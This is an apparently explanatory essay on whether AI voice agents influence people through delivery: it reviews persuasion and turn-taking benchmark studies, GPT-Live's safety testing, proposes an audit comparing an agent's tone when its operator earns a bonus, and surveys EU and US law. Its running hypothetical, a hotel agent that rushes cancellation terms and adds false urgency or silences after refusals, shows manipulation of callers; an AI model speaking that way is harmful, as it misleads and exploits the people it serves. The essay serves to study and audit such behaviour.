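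Participants in the audio group also saw a transcript during the conversation, so they could have read every argument and paid little attention to the voice. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether AI can still persuade people in a spoken format than about whether the voice contributes to the persuasion.

The repeated ratings are the more useful part of the study, because you can't tell from a single rating at the end whether a change is steady or a large one that is already fading. Among the people whose ratings the researchers grouped, ratings barely changed for about half, while the rest shifted early and then partly drifted back.

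### OpenAI's 2024 test against human speakers

OpenAI tested how persuasive GPT-4o's voice was before the teams led by Busby and Frantzi used the model. The company's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's risks, describes a survey of more than 3,800 people in US states where the Senate race wasn't close. Some participants listened to recorded clips and others had conversations. In both formats, either the AI or a person tried to change their political opinions.

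The AI's clips had 78 per cent of the effect of the human clips, and its conversations had 65 per cent of the effect of human conversations. A week later, the measured effects were close to zero, at 0.8 per cent for AI conversations and −0.72 per cent for AI clips. OpenAI rated the model's voice as a low persuasion risk, while its text barely reached medium.

OpenAI compared GPT-4o's text with articles by professional writers and its voice with human speech, so those ratings don't show that it was less persuasive aloud than in writing. The people and the AI presumably also used different arguments, so the gap between them could reflect weaker content, weaker delivery or both.

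The ratios are also out of date. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which newer models were more persuasive than skilled people when both had to type. A similar test with speech could turn out differently, because good human speakers could use tone and timing. But today's voice models can use those too, and the 2024 result is a poor guide to how well they would do.

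### Four weeks with a neutral or expressive voice

A voice that people talk to every day could influence them without arguing for anything. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tested this in a trial that compared text with a neutral and a more engaging ChatGPT voice. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which appears to draw on the same trial, reports that participants had to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics.

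This design can come closer to isolating the effect of delivery than a simple comparison of voice and text, because participants in two groups both listened and spoke. But configuring the model to sound more expressive may also have changed its words, so the design doesn't fully isolate delivery.

In the main results, published in 2025, voice users at first seemed less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text users. This doesn't fit the simple worry that an engaging voice makes people lonelier and more dependent. Voice users' advantage shrank with heavy use, especially among those with the neutral voice. But participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the daily minimum, so heavy use could have been a result of loneliness as easily as a cause.

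Dependence is also different from compliance. Someone who relies on a chatbot for company might be more willing to buy what it recommends, but measuring loneliness can't show whether they are. A company might also adopt an engaging voice because it keeps people talking, even if the voice doesn't make the chatbot's suggestions more convincing.

### What facts leave for delivery to do

In typed conversations, much of the persuasion comes from facts. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, a Nature study of conversations about elections in three countries, separated the effect of facts from that of tailoring the message to the person, and found that facts were central while tailoring was largely unnecessary. However, LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* reports that the most fact-heavy arguments in research by Hackenburg and colleagues also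 tended to be less accurate.

All of those facts would appear in a transcript. If typed words alone can move political attitudes by about 10 points out of 100, the same shift from a spoken agent can be explained without any special effect of voice. The largest shift in the trial by Frantzi and colleagues, 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 10, is proportionally similar. But the topics were different, and Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to persuade while Frantzi and colleagues did not. Speaking could therefore have made the AI more or less persuasive than typing, even though the figures are similar.

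Speech might even weaken an argument that depends on facts, because listeners, unlike readers, usually can't go back over a statistic. Frantzi and colleagues limited each reply to 125 tokens, or roughly 90 words, which takes about half a minute to say and leaves little room for much evidence. Pace could then matter because it determines how many facts people can follow, as the experiments by Guyer and colleagues suggest.

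Facts may limit the effect of delivery on attitudes but not on behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, and found that those that changed attitudes most weren't those that changed behaviour most. Telling models to use information made them better at changing attitudes but not at getting people to act. In a second study, how much people felt they had learned predicted attitude change (r = 0.85) but not behaviour (r = −0.16, p = 0.70). The p-value suggests the second correlation is based on only about eight groups, so it is weak evidence that learning has no effect on behaviour.

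Something other than information apparently got people to act. The conversations were typed, so it wasn't tone of voice, but the finding makes it risky to predict from results about political opinions how a voice agent could affect sales or consent. The trial with the talking whale had a similar result. All four characters changed which products people picked, but only the whale improved their environmental attitudes compared with no conversation. However, those characters had faces as well as voices, and nobody had to pay for the products.

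## How influence through delivery could be measured in a voice model

Developers already measure the timing of voice models to the millisecond, mostly to make conversation smoother. A model that answers promptly and never interrupts can still rush through its mention of a cancellation fee and score just as well on the usual tests.

### Takeover rate and latency

*Full-Duplex-Bench* (Lin, Lian and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test, now used by many researchers, that plays recorded speech to a model and logs when the model talks. A takeover is anything the model says apart from a backchannel, which the paper defines as a sound of less than a second with fewer than two words. The takeover rate is the share of recordings in which the model takes over. It should be high when the speaker has finished and low when the speaker has only paused in mid-sentence. Latency is the average time between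 the end of the speaker's turn and the start of the model's reply, counting only the recordings in which the model took over.

In results from 2025, Moshi took 94 per cent of its turns, after an average of 0.27 seconds, which is close to human speed. But it also took over during 98 per cent of the pauses in natural conversation. Gemini Live took over during only 31 per cent of those pauses, but it missed about a third of its turns and needed 1.3 seconds to reply.

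A low latency can mean that a system responds quickly or that it doesn't wait for the user to finish. *FLEXI* (2025) attributes Moshi's short delays largely to interrupting the user. *Decoupling Turn-Taking from Semantics* (2026) points out that the official calculation assigns zero latency to any reply that starts early, which lowers the average for a system that often replies early.

Newer systems have improved on this trade-off. The counselling model in *CounselPlex* (2026) took 99.2 per cent of its turns and broke into about 21 per cent of natural pauses, though it needed almost a second to reply and produced no backchannels. *HiThink Turn* (2026) describes a separate module for controlling turns and reports a response latency of 0.63 seconds.

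*TURNBENCH* (Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on 30 hours of conversation between pairs of voice actors, in six styles ranging from casual chat to argument. The recordings are short and mostly in English. The test measured how many ends of turns each system recognised, how often it mistook a pause for an ending, and how long it took. Gemini 3.1 Live recognised 66 per cent of the endings and mistook only 2 per cent of the pauses for endings, with a typical delay of 1.2 seconds. The best detector, a program that predicts who will speak next but doesn't talk, recognised 85 per cent of the endings after 0.37 seconds. People typically began speaking 0.15 seconds before the other person had finished.

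Moshi detected only 23 per cent of the endings, although it had taken 94 per cent of its turns in the earlier test. The conversations averaged nearly 12 minutes, and Moshi gradually fell silent. A test of a sales agent should therefore run whole calls, since a model's behaviour in a ten-second clip may not last. TurnBench also does not score interruptions by full-duplex models, a tactic an auditor would want to check.

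### Whose silence is it?

He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *InteractionBench*, tested seven systems, including GPT-Live, with the same recorded user speech. GPT-Live had the best timing at the user's end of the connection, where it passed 86 per cent of the items. But the connection delayed its voice by about 1.5 seconds. When the researchers used the server's clock to remove that delay, its score fell to 56 per cent. At the user's end it had spoken during 7 of 30 mid-sentence pauses, while on the server's clock it spoke during 28. Network delay was making an eager model sound patient. (The instructions also asked it to correct grammar on request, which may have made it readier to speak.)

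When a caller refuses something and then hears two seconds of silence, the model may have chosen only half a second of it, with the rest caused by technical delay. An auditor needs timings recorded at the caller's end to study the effect of the silence, and timings from the server to determine how much of it the model chose.

Some designs would make influence through delivery easier to measure. *An LLM Is All You Need* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses every 80 milliseconds whether to speak or stay quiet, and writes each choice into its text output as a special symbol. Researchers could use a log of those symbols to distinguish silences the system chose from those caused by network delay.

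Researchers also disagree about what counts as taking a turn. Suppose a caller stops to think and the model says "mhm, yeah" in under a second. Lin and colleagues would count this as taking a turn because it has two words. The multilingual test in *M3-DuplexBench* (2026) would treat it as a backchannel because its limit is four transcribed chunks. The rule used by He and colleagues counts any sound during a pause as taking a turn. An auditor who reports that an agent "interrupts in 10 per cent of pauses" also needs to state the rule used.

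### Scoring timing by what the speaker wants

A quick reply isn't always the right one. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure*, had annotators label 9,728 moments in conversation by what the speaker seemed to intend. The speaker might want an immediate answer, want the listener to reflect, expect no answer to a rhetorical question, be holding the floor, be inviting a friendly overlap such as a backchannel, or have abandoned the sentence. They then fitted a distribution of human reply times to each intention and measured how far a system departed from it:

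error = ∫ w(t) × [P(t) − 1(y ≤ t)]² dt

Here y is the time at which the system starts to speak, and P(t) is the probability that a person would have started by time t. The term 1(y ≤ t) is 0 until the system starts and 1 from then on. The weight w(t) is largest around the times people usually reply, so errors there count more.

The best of eleven systems, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2, scored 0.47 overall, compared with 0.86 for people. People replied within a second to 78 per cent of requests for an immediate answer, but to only 12 per cent of remarks that called for reflection. Moshi replied that quickly at least 95 per cent of the time in both cases. The new scores also correlated much more closely with human judgements than the older pass-or-fail scores did (0.81, compared with 0.46).

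This is a real improvement, but a system can score well on all of these tests while timing its speech to benefit a seller. For example, a system that quickly answers a question about a hidden fee with a lie still gets a good timing score. Lin and colleagues leave users of their test to decide which behaviour is desirable, and He and colleagues note that theirs doesn't cover safety or listeners' preferences.

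### What OpenAI tested before releasing GPT-Live

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes the safety tests for the model's July release. OpenAI ran one set of tests on difficult recordings from users who had agreed to share them, and another on prompts it wrote to probe the limits of its policies and then converted to speech. In both, it checked whether the model's response was safe, in categories such as sexual content and emotional reliance.

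GPT-Live-1 generally did as well as or better than the model behind Advanced Voice Mode. On emotional reliance, its score with real recordings fell from 0.88 to 0.82, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The card reports no measure of how the model's tone or timing affects listeners. OpenAI also doesn't say whether its graders considered the sound of a response or only its words. If they considered only the words, a model could pass by telling a lonely user to see more of their friends, even if its tender tone led the user to call it again the next evening.

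OpenAI also had people inside and outside the company try to make the model misbehave, a practice called red teaming. Scams and manipulation were on their list, but the card gives no separate results for them. It also isn't clear whether the testers asked the model to help a scammer or checked whether it would manipulate them. The model's delivery matters more directly to the second risk.

The card contains no persuasion experiment like the one OpenAI ran with GPT-4o's voice in 2024. The severe-risk categories OpenAI reviewed this time were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

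### Manipulative words read aloud

Another approach would be to use software to flag manipulation in call audio. *Detecting Mental Manipulation in Speech via Synthetic Multi-Speaker Dialogue* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. The study used a speech synthesiser to read out film dialogues that earlier researchers had labelled as manipulative or not from the scripts.

Qwen2.5-Omni, an audio model, detected 35 per cent of 250 manipulative clips and wrongly flagged 18 per cent of 90 non-manipulative ones. In earlier work with written dialogues, GPT-4 Turbo was right 72 per cent of the time. Because the models differ, comparing these results can't show how much harder manipulation is to detect in audio than in text. The researchers had also tried other audio models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, but dropped them because they flagged too many non-manipulative clips.

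Eight student volunteers then judged 100 of the dialogues, half of which had originally been labelled manipulative. Their majority verdict matched the label for 72 per cent of the written versions and 56 per cent of the spoken ones. Guessing would match about 50 per cent, and with only 100 recordings, 56 per cent isn't reliably better than that.

People and software may therefore both miss spoken manipulation. But the labels came from scripts, so a judgement that differs from the label isn't necessarily wrong. A synthesiser also won't necessarily deliver a line from a film as a manipulator would, and the researchers put 0.2 seconds of silence between all turns. The study tested whether listeners notice manipulative wording read aloud by a synthesiser, not whether they notice a manipulative delivery of ordinary wording. Chen and colleagues add that manipulation that is hard to detect isn't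 necessarily more harmful, because a flat synthetic delivery may also make it less effective.

Even a perfect listener couldn't always tell from a recording whether an agent's delivery is manipulative. The hotel agent that says "There are two left at this price" in a hurried voice sounds the same whether the rooms are about to sell out or nobody else is looking at them. Testing whether the agent's voice changes when there is money to be made would be more informative.

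### Part one: does a stake change the model's delivery?

An auditor could compare a model's delivery when its operator does and doesn't have a stake in the caller's choice. For example, a hotel's voice agent might offer a flexible rate and a non-refundable one. In half of the test calls, the agent's instructions would say that the hotel earns the same from both, and in the other half that the hotel earns a bonus for each non-refundable booking. The simulated caller and all other instructions would stay the same. The model's delivery without the bonus would be the baseline, so the auditor wouldn't need to define a neutral voice.

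Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) made a similar comparison in text in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a randomly selected fifth of the books were marked as sponsored. When a chatbot described all the books neutrally and listed the sponsored ones first, 27 per cent of people picked a sponsored book. When the chatbot was instructed to steer people towards the sponsored books, 61 per cent picked one. Wording alone can therefore strongly influence choices, so a test of delivery has to control for it.

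In the hotel calls, the auditor would look for these shifts:

| Feature | What to measure | Worrying change when there is a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Speech rate | Speed of the cancellation terms relative to the rest of the call | The terms become faster |
| Pitch variation | Semitones of movement while describing each rate | Only the non-refundable rate sounds exciting |
| Pause before a request | Silence before "Shall I book it?" | It changes only before the profitable offer |
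| Gap after a refusal | Time from the caller's "no" to the agent's next word | It becomes longer |
| Interruptions | Share of the caller's turns that the agent cuts off | They increase when the caller objects |

Software should make these measurements where possible, because people disagree about how speech sounds. In *Beyond Naturalness* (2026), raters agreed fairly well on whether the speech rate was appropriate (0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement), but less well on intonation (0.47) and expressiveness (0.46). Raters would probably agree no better on whether an agent sounded "pushy".

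Differences in wording could still cause a false alarm. An agent with a bonus might use longer sentences or ask more questions, and both affect pace and pitch. The auditor can reduce this problem by comparing sentences that appear in both sets of calls, such as the cancellation terms. The auditor can also add a third set in which the bonus is for flexible bookings. If the agent rushes the drawbacks of whichever rate pays the bonus, its stake in selling that rate is the best explanation. If it speaks faster whenever the instructions mention money, the change may have a more innocent cause.

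A finding of no change also needs care, because the model may be unable to do what the auditor is looking for. *Instruct-FD* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared how six full-duplex systems behaved in the same conversations with and without instructions about turn-taking. Telling Gemini to make backchannels at suitable moments raised its success rate by 42.5 percentage points. But when told to interrupt, for example if users contradicted themselves, none of the systems did so correctly more than 12 per cent of the time. If such a system doesn't interrupt objections when it has a bonus to earn, that may be because it can't interrupt reliably, not because it is holding back.

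The auditor can check this by running another set of calls with explicit instructions to read the terms quickly and wait three seconds after a refusal. If the agent can follow these instructions but doesn't behave this way for a bonus, the result is reassuring. If it can't follow them, the test has to wait for a model that can.

Most of this work needs no human participants. *τ-Voice* (2026) describes simulated callers whose interruptions and backchannels researchers can adjust. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues) uses an automated examiner that can run a conversation at a fast or slow pace. Simulated callers like these could refuse an offer politely, angrily or after a hesitation, and repeat each refusal the same way in every set of calls.

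The auditor should choose the five measurements in advance. If the measurements were independent, testing each at the usual 5 per cent threshold would give about a 23 per cent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁵). A threshold of 1 per cent each would lower that chance to about 5 per cent. Detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations would then take about 580 calls in each set. At GPT-Live's price of five cents a minute, the voice layer for 1,160 five-minute calls would cost $290.

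Comparing calls made under different instructions can miss delivery habits the agent learned in training. If training on completed sales has taught an agent to hold a silence after refusals, both sets of calls will contain the same long silence. The auditor would then have to compare the model before and after that training, which requires the company's cooperation.

### Part two: does the delivery change what people do?

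A change in delivery might have no effect on anyone, so the auditor tests it by making two recordings of the same script. Delivery A has the pace, pitch and pauses that the agent used when it could earn a bonus, and delivery B has those it used when it couldn't. Software randomly assigns each listener to one recording, and the auditor counts how many in each group accept the offer.

Delivery effect = P(comply | words, delivery A) − P(comply | words, delivery B)

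P(comply | words, delivery A) is the probability that someone accepts after hearing those words in delivery A.

Matching the words is hard because GPT-Live may paraphrase a script, so the auditor would probably have to copy the measured delivery onto a separate synthetic voice. The copy might not preserve the features of the delivery that mattered. *Hear2Act* (2026), which tests whether assistants respond to a user's tone, checked that the intended difference survived speech synthesis before running the main comparison. An auditor should do the same by measuring both recordings, and should avoid exaggerating the agent's habits. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026), a study of sarcasm, limited its edits to values that occurred in natural speech. Here, edits should stay within the values the agent produced on its own.

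The example below uses invented numbers and adds a second script. The agent said the "plain words" when it had no bonus to earn and the "sales words" when it did. Each percentage is the share of listeners who booked the non-refundable room.

| Invented results | Delivery B (no bonus) | Delivery A (bonus) | Delivery effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain words | 40% | 43% | 3 points |
| Sales words | 50% | 55% | 5 points |
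| Effect of wording | 10 points | 12 points | |

Comparing only the two complete agents would show that the bonus raised bookings from 40 to 55 per cent, but not how much of the increase came from the voice. In this example, delivery adds 3 points to the plain words and 5 to the sales words. The effect of the voice depends on the script, perhaps because a confident tone helps more when there is a claim to be confident about. An auditor should therefore test several scripts and report the effect for each, as well as the average.

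Identifying which feature was responsible takes a larger design. *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?* (2026) is a useful example. It combined two levels each of pitch variation, loudness and duration to make eight deliveries of each of 24 sentences. Each of 66 listeners heard every sentence once, with three sentences in each delivery. A study of decisions would need many more people, because a participant can rate sarcasm 24 times in a row but can't believably repeat a decision such as booking a hotel room that often.

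Testing the effect of silence after a refusal needs a different set-up, because it requires a live caller who refuses. The auditor could have software play fixed lines in reply to the caller and, when the caller says no, randomly choose a short or long gap before the next line. Callers who accept straight away never hear the gap, so including them would dilute the result.

The auditor would still have to find out whether a positive effect came from manipulation. If 55 per cent accept after hearing the terms quickly and 50 per cent after hearing them slowly, more of the slow group may have understood the cancellation fee. The auditor should ask listeners afterwards what it would cost to cancel. If the fast delivery produces more bookings and fewer correct answers, that is good evidence that it works by keeping people from understanding. If both groups understand the fee equally well, the auditor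 would have to check for other false impressions, such as that the room was about to be booked by someone else.

### Why the test needs about 3,100 people

Suppose the true figures are 55 and 50 per cent. The auditor wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, using the conventional 5 per cent significance level. With p₁ and p₂ for the two acceptance rates, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

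n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. The term in square brackets measures how much individual yes-or-no answers vary.

n = 7.84 × (0.2475 + 0.25) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,560

The whole trial would need about 3,120 people to test one script, one voice and one pair of deliveries. The Mandarin study that reported enormous effects of voice had 36 participants. Even Van Zant and Berger's choice experiment, with 1,313 listeners, had only about a 60 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of the size it found.

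Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small effects become expensive very quickly.

| Acceptance rates | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | 380 |
| 55% and 50% | 1,560 |
| 52% and 50% | 9,800 |
| 51% and 50% | 39,200 |
| 50.5% and 50% | 157,000 |

No outside auditor is likely to recruit 314,000 people to detect a change of half a percentage point, though a change that small could still be profitable for a company that handles millions of calls. A null result from the 3,120-person trial would mean that the effect is probably smaller than about 3.5 points in either direction, which is useful but doesn't show that the delivery is harmless. Detecting smaller effects would probably require the company's own call records, and would work only if the company had varied the delivery at random.

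### When the agent adapts to the caller

Unlike a recording, a live agent can change its tone when a caller hesitates, so a trial that uses recordings can miss some of the agent's influence. Suppose (with invented numbers again) that half of all callers accept 55 per cent of the time when the agent is warm and 45 per cent when it is brisk, and that these rates are reversed for the other half. The warm and brisk recordings would each get 50 per cent acceptance overall, and the trial would find no delivery effect. A live agent that recognised each caller's type and chose its tone to match would get 55 per cent from both groups.

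Researchers could test whether matching delivery to each caller increases influence with a yoked control, a design that psychologists use to separate the effect of an event from the effect of its timing. The agent reads a fixed script to callers in the first group and adjusts its tone, pace and gaps to each of them. Each caller in the second group hears the same script with the adjustments that the agent made for one caller in the first. Both groups hear the same mixture of warm and brisk speech, so if the first group accepts more often, the matching of delivery to caller must be the cause. The design works less well for interruptions and backchannels, which make little sense at moments chosen for another caller's speech.

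Current systems may not be very good at such matching. Shamsaie and Modarressi gave each system a profile of how the speaker tended to pause and take turns, then swapped in the profile of someone with the opposite habits. Human timing differed substantially between the two kinds of speaker, while the systems' timing hardly changed. But GPT-Live wasn't among the eleven systems, and responding to a written profile is different from responding to an audible hesitation. Separate software that detected hesitation could also compensate for the model's poor matching.

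Live trials in which the agent can also choose its words would be the most realistic, and Frantzi and colleagues showed that researchers can run them with hundreds of people. But these trials measure the agent's total influence, so replay is still needed to find out how much of it comes from the voice.

### Other languages and simulated listeners

Part one should transfer between languages fairly well, since it compares a model with itself. If an agent leaves longer gaps in Danish than in Japanese, it should do so with and without the bonus. The software needs some adjustment, because a rule that separates backchannels from interruptions in English would misclassify the frequent, friendly overlap in a Korean call.

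Part two has to be repeated with new listeners for each language or country, because the same delay can make a different impression elsewhere. A result for English is also weak evidence of whether a fast reading of the terms would work in Mandarin. A trial of this size in ten languages would need about 31,200 people. Most existing tests are based mainly on English too. Shamsaie and Modarressi fitted their human reply times to English conversations, and even within English, the best system scored 0.07 lower with Indian speakers than with North American ones.

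Simulated listeners would be much cheaper than human participants, and the researchers who studied synthetic sarcasm asked an audio model to act as a participant in a listening experiment. But a model may not react to a voice for the same reasons people do. *When Models Hear What They Expect* links audio models' false alarms about sarcasm to particular acoustic patterns. A model with this kind of bias could respond to a delivery that wouldn't affect a human caller, or fail to respond to one that would.

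Other simulators take no account of delivery. The one Moore and colleagues built for their study of persuasion breaks each message into separate claims, updates a simulated person's beliefs and writes a reply. This is a sensible way to model an argument, but the two recordings in part two make exactly the same claims, so a simulator that worked only from claims would show no delivery effect however the agent spoke.

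Simulated people are more useful as callers in part one, where they only have to refuse in the same way each time. They could also help choose which deliveries are worth testing on humans. Before anyone relied on them for more than that, they would have to predict the results of unseen human trials, including trials in which the voice made no difference.

### Ethical limits

In part two, researchers try to influence people in a way that may turn out to be manipulative. Telling participants in advance exactly what is being varied could change how they listen. A common compromise is to get consent for a study of conversations with AI, withhold some details and explain them afterwards. In the four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, all participants gave informed consent, but the researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

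Salvi and colleagues' experiment is a good model for giving participants a real choice while keeping the harm small. Participants could keep the e-book they had chosen or take a dollar instead. The researchers then told them which books the chatbot had been promoting and let them decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups the chatbot had tried to persuade, and by about 1 point among people who had used an ordinary search page.

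A voice trial could use the same second decision as a measurement. If many more people cancel after learning about delivery A than after learning about delivery B, they presumably don't endorse how A influenced them. Some might cancel only because they resent the trick, so the difference could reflect resentment as well as regret. Counting cancellations is still better than asking people whether they felt manipulated, since fewer than one in four people noticed any bias when Salvi and colleagues' chatbot was promoting books.

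These protections also limit what researchers can learn from a trial. An ethics committee might approve a trial in which a voice agent pushes people towards the wrong e-book, but it shouldn't approve one that pushes confused 80-year-olds into loans. The results would therefore come mostly from healthy adults making small, reversible choices. People who are frightened, lonely or in debt might respond more strongly, but researchers would have to study them using recordings of past calls or choices that can't hurt them.

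People could also misuse the findings. For example, if a trial identifies the most profitable length of pause after a refusal, a dishonest seller could copy it. Researchers could publish the method and the size of the effect, but share the exact settings only with the developer and with auditors who need to repeat the test.

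## Whether disclosure or other limits are warranted

Suppose a hotel's voice agent opens every call by saying that it is an AI. When a caller hesitates over a room, the agent asks "Shall I book it?" more urgently than usual, because the hotel has found that an urgent tone sells more rooms. Nobody else is looking at the room, but the agent never claims that anyone is, so it says nothing false.

Several laws in the EU and the United States could apply to this agent. Most deal with who is speaking or what the speaker says, so they are hard to apply to a misleading tone of voice.

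### The EU's duty to disclose

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to design conversational AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that an amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed some of the Act's other deadlines but not this one. Companies that ignore the requirement risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

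The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the duty applies to phone calls. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The agent should say at the start that it is an AI, for example "This is an AI-powered assistant". A distinctive sound isn't enough, and neither is a vague word like "assistant" on its own. An agent that makes bookings or negotiates must also say whom it is acting for, and any agent must say that it is an AI when asked. Riskier conversations, such as those about insurance or with elderly people, will probably need periodic reminders.

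A company doesn't have to tell callers they are talking to an AI if that is already obvious, but the European Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt". A human-sounding voice counts against the exception, so a company with a more natural-sounding agent will find it harder to rely on.

The hotel's agent satisfies this duty with its first sentence, whatever tone it uses later. But the guidelines add that complying with Article 50 doesn't make a practice lawful under the rest of the Act.

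A related duty requires companies to mark synthetic audio so that software can detect it. The duty began to apply on 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before August, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). The mark may help someone check a recording later, but callers learn nothing from it during the call.

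### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since February 2025. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* lists four conditions, all of which a practice must meet to fall under this ban.

| Condition | The hotel's urgent tone |
|---|---|
| A company sells or uses an AI system | Met |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Arguably met, because the urgency is false |
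| The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Uncertain |
| The result is significant harm, or is reasonably likely to be | Unlikely for one hotel room |

Two of the guidelines' examples of banned techniques resemble the urgent tone. One is background audio that makes people anxious, and the other is "temporal manipulation", which changes users' sense of time and makes them impatient. Either technique would break the law only if it also met the law's other conditions.

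The ban doesn't require intent. The European Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. A company whose agent learned to stay silent after refusals therefore couldn't defend itself just by showing that nobody had planned it. The company would have a better defence if the behaviour was incidental and it had taken suitable precautions.

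The third condition requires more than a minor influence. Even if urgency persuaded five more callers in 100, a regulator would have to decide whether it had appreciably impaired their ability to make an informed decision. Evidence that callers wrongly believed the room was about to be taken would help the regulator decide.

The hotel's best defence is probably that the harm to each caller is too small. Suppose the tone changes one decision in 200 over ten million calls, and each affected caller pays €120 for a room they wouldn't otherwise have booked. Together they spend €6 million, but each loses at most €120. Under the guidelines, the number of people affected is relevant, but the effect on each individual must also be significant. Article 5 is therefore poorly suited to dealing with a company that takes a little money from many people.

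The ban is more likely to apply to a loan or an investment. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* reports that the ban covers dark patterns, designs that steer users against their own interests, when they manipulate people into substantial financial commitments. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also describes the threshold as high, and notes that the ban doesn't cover emotional appeals that are transparent and accurate. The hotel couldn't easily use that exception, since its agent's tone misleads callers about how soon they need to decide.

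A second ban in Article 5 covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. It too requires significant harm, but not proof that the system impaired an informed decision. The European Commission thinks it may protect people with too much debt, which matters for automated debt collectors. It doesn't cover loneliness, so only the first ban could apply to a hotel that used extra warmth on lonely callers.

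Violations of Article 5 can cost a company €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The guidelines recommend a narrow reading partly because the fines are so high.

### Software that hears hesitation

The hotel's agent has to detect a caller's hesitation in order to add urgency at the right moment. This may make it an "emotion recognition system" under another part of the Act, meaning a system whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can include how they speak. A company that uses such a system must tell the people exposed to it.

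It isn't clear whether detecting hesitation meets the definition of emotion recognition. Software that only measures the length of a pause probably doesn't, but software that uses the pause and a wavering voice to infer that the caller is about to refuse might be inferring an intention. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that, under EU guidelines, companies can't avoid the rules by relabelling anger as an "angry attitude". Software that infers hesitation only from the words in a transcript probably falls outside the definition.

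The European Commission says that even where the duty applies, the AI Act doesn't require companies to explain why they use emotion recognition, though data protection law may. A hotel could meet this duty by telling callers that software analyses emotion in their voices, without mentioning that it uses the results to sell rooms.

Emotion recognition systems also count as high-risk, which brings further duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the amending law postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Employers already can't use such systems on their staff, except for medical or safety reasons. A hotel may therefore be allowed to analyse its customers' feelings but not its receptionists'.

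### Unfair sales practices in the EU

The EU's older consumer law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, fits the hotel case better. It covers practices that are likely to lead an average consumer to make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have made. A regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone made such a decision or suffered significant harm.

According to the European Commission, the EU's Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can mislead if a company presents it in a way that distorts the consumer's decision. That could cover a true sentence spoken with false urgency. The directive also bans outright any false statement that an offer will last only a very short time. The hotel could reply that its agent made no such statement, so a regulator would probably need to rely on the general rule against misleading presentation.

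Evidence is the main difficulty. A complaint based on a transcript would contain only the words "Shall I book it?", without their timing or prosody. The two-part test described earlier could supply that missing evidence.

### Calls and sales in the United States

On 8 February 2024, the FCC (2024), which regulates US telecommunications, announced a ruling on AI-generated voices in robocalls. As JD Supra explains, the ruling applied the existing restrictions on artificial voices to AI voices but didn't ban them altogether. The FCC's headline, "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal", therefore overstates the ruling.

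For telemarketing, the TCPA's restrictions on artificial or prerecorded voices generally require the person's written consent before the call. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) adds that they apply even when a live agent controls the artificial voice, so they still cover a salesperson who chooses the words and has software speak them.

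The ruling became less secure in June 2025, when the Supreme Court held in McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson that trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of this law in civil cases. The restrictions also cover only calls that a company makes, so they wouldn't apply when a customer phones the hotel. If the hotel phoned a past guest who had given consent, the restrictions wouldn't limit the use of an urgent tone.

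State laws on bots mostly concern identity too. California's, in force since 2019, bans using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. Its definition covers automated online accounts, so an ordinary phone call probably falls outside it. Maine's 2025 law covers spoken chatbots and requires a clear notice if a reasonable consumer might otherwise think they were dealing with a person. Utah requires companies to disclose that they are using AI when a consumer clearly asks, and it has stricter rules for some licensed professions. The hotel's agent would comply with all three laws because it says at the start that it is an AI.

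The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive or unfair practices in general. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice, and a falsely urgent tone of voice could qualify. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Under this test, unlike under the EU's Article 5, small losses to many people can count as substantial. The hotel would argue that callers can avoid the injury by hanging up.

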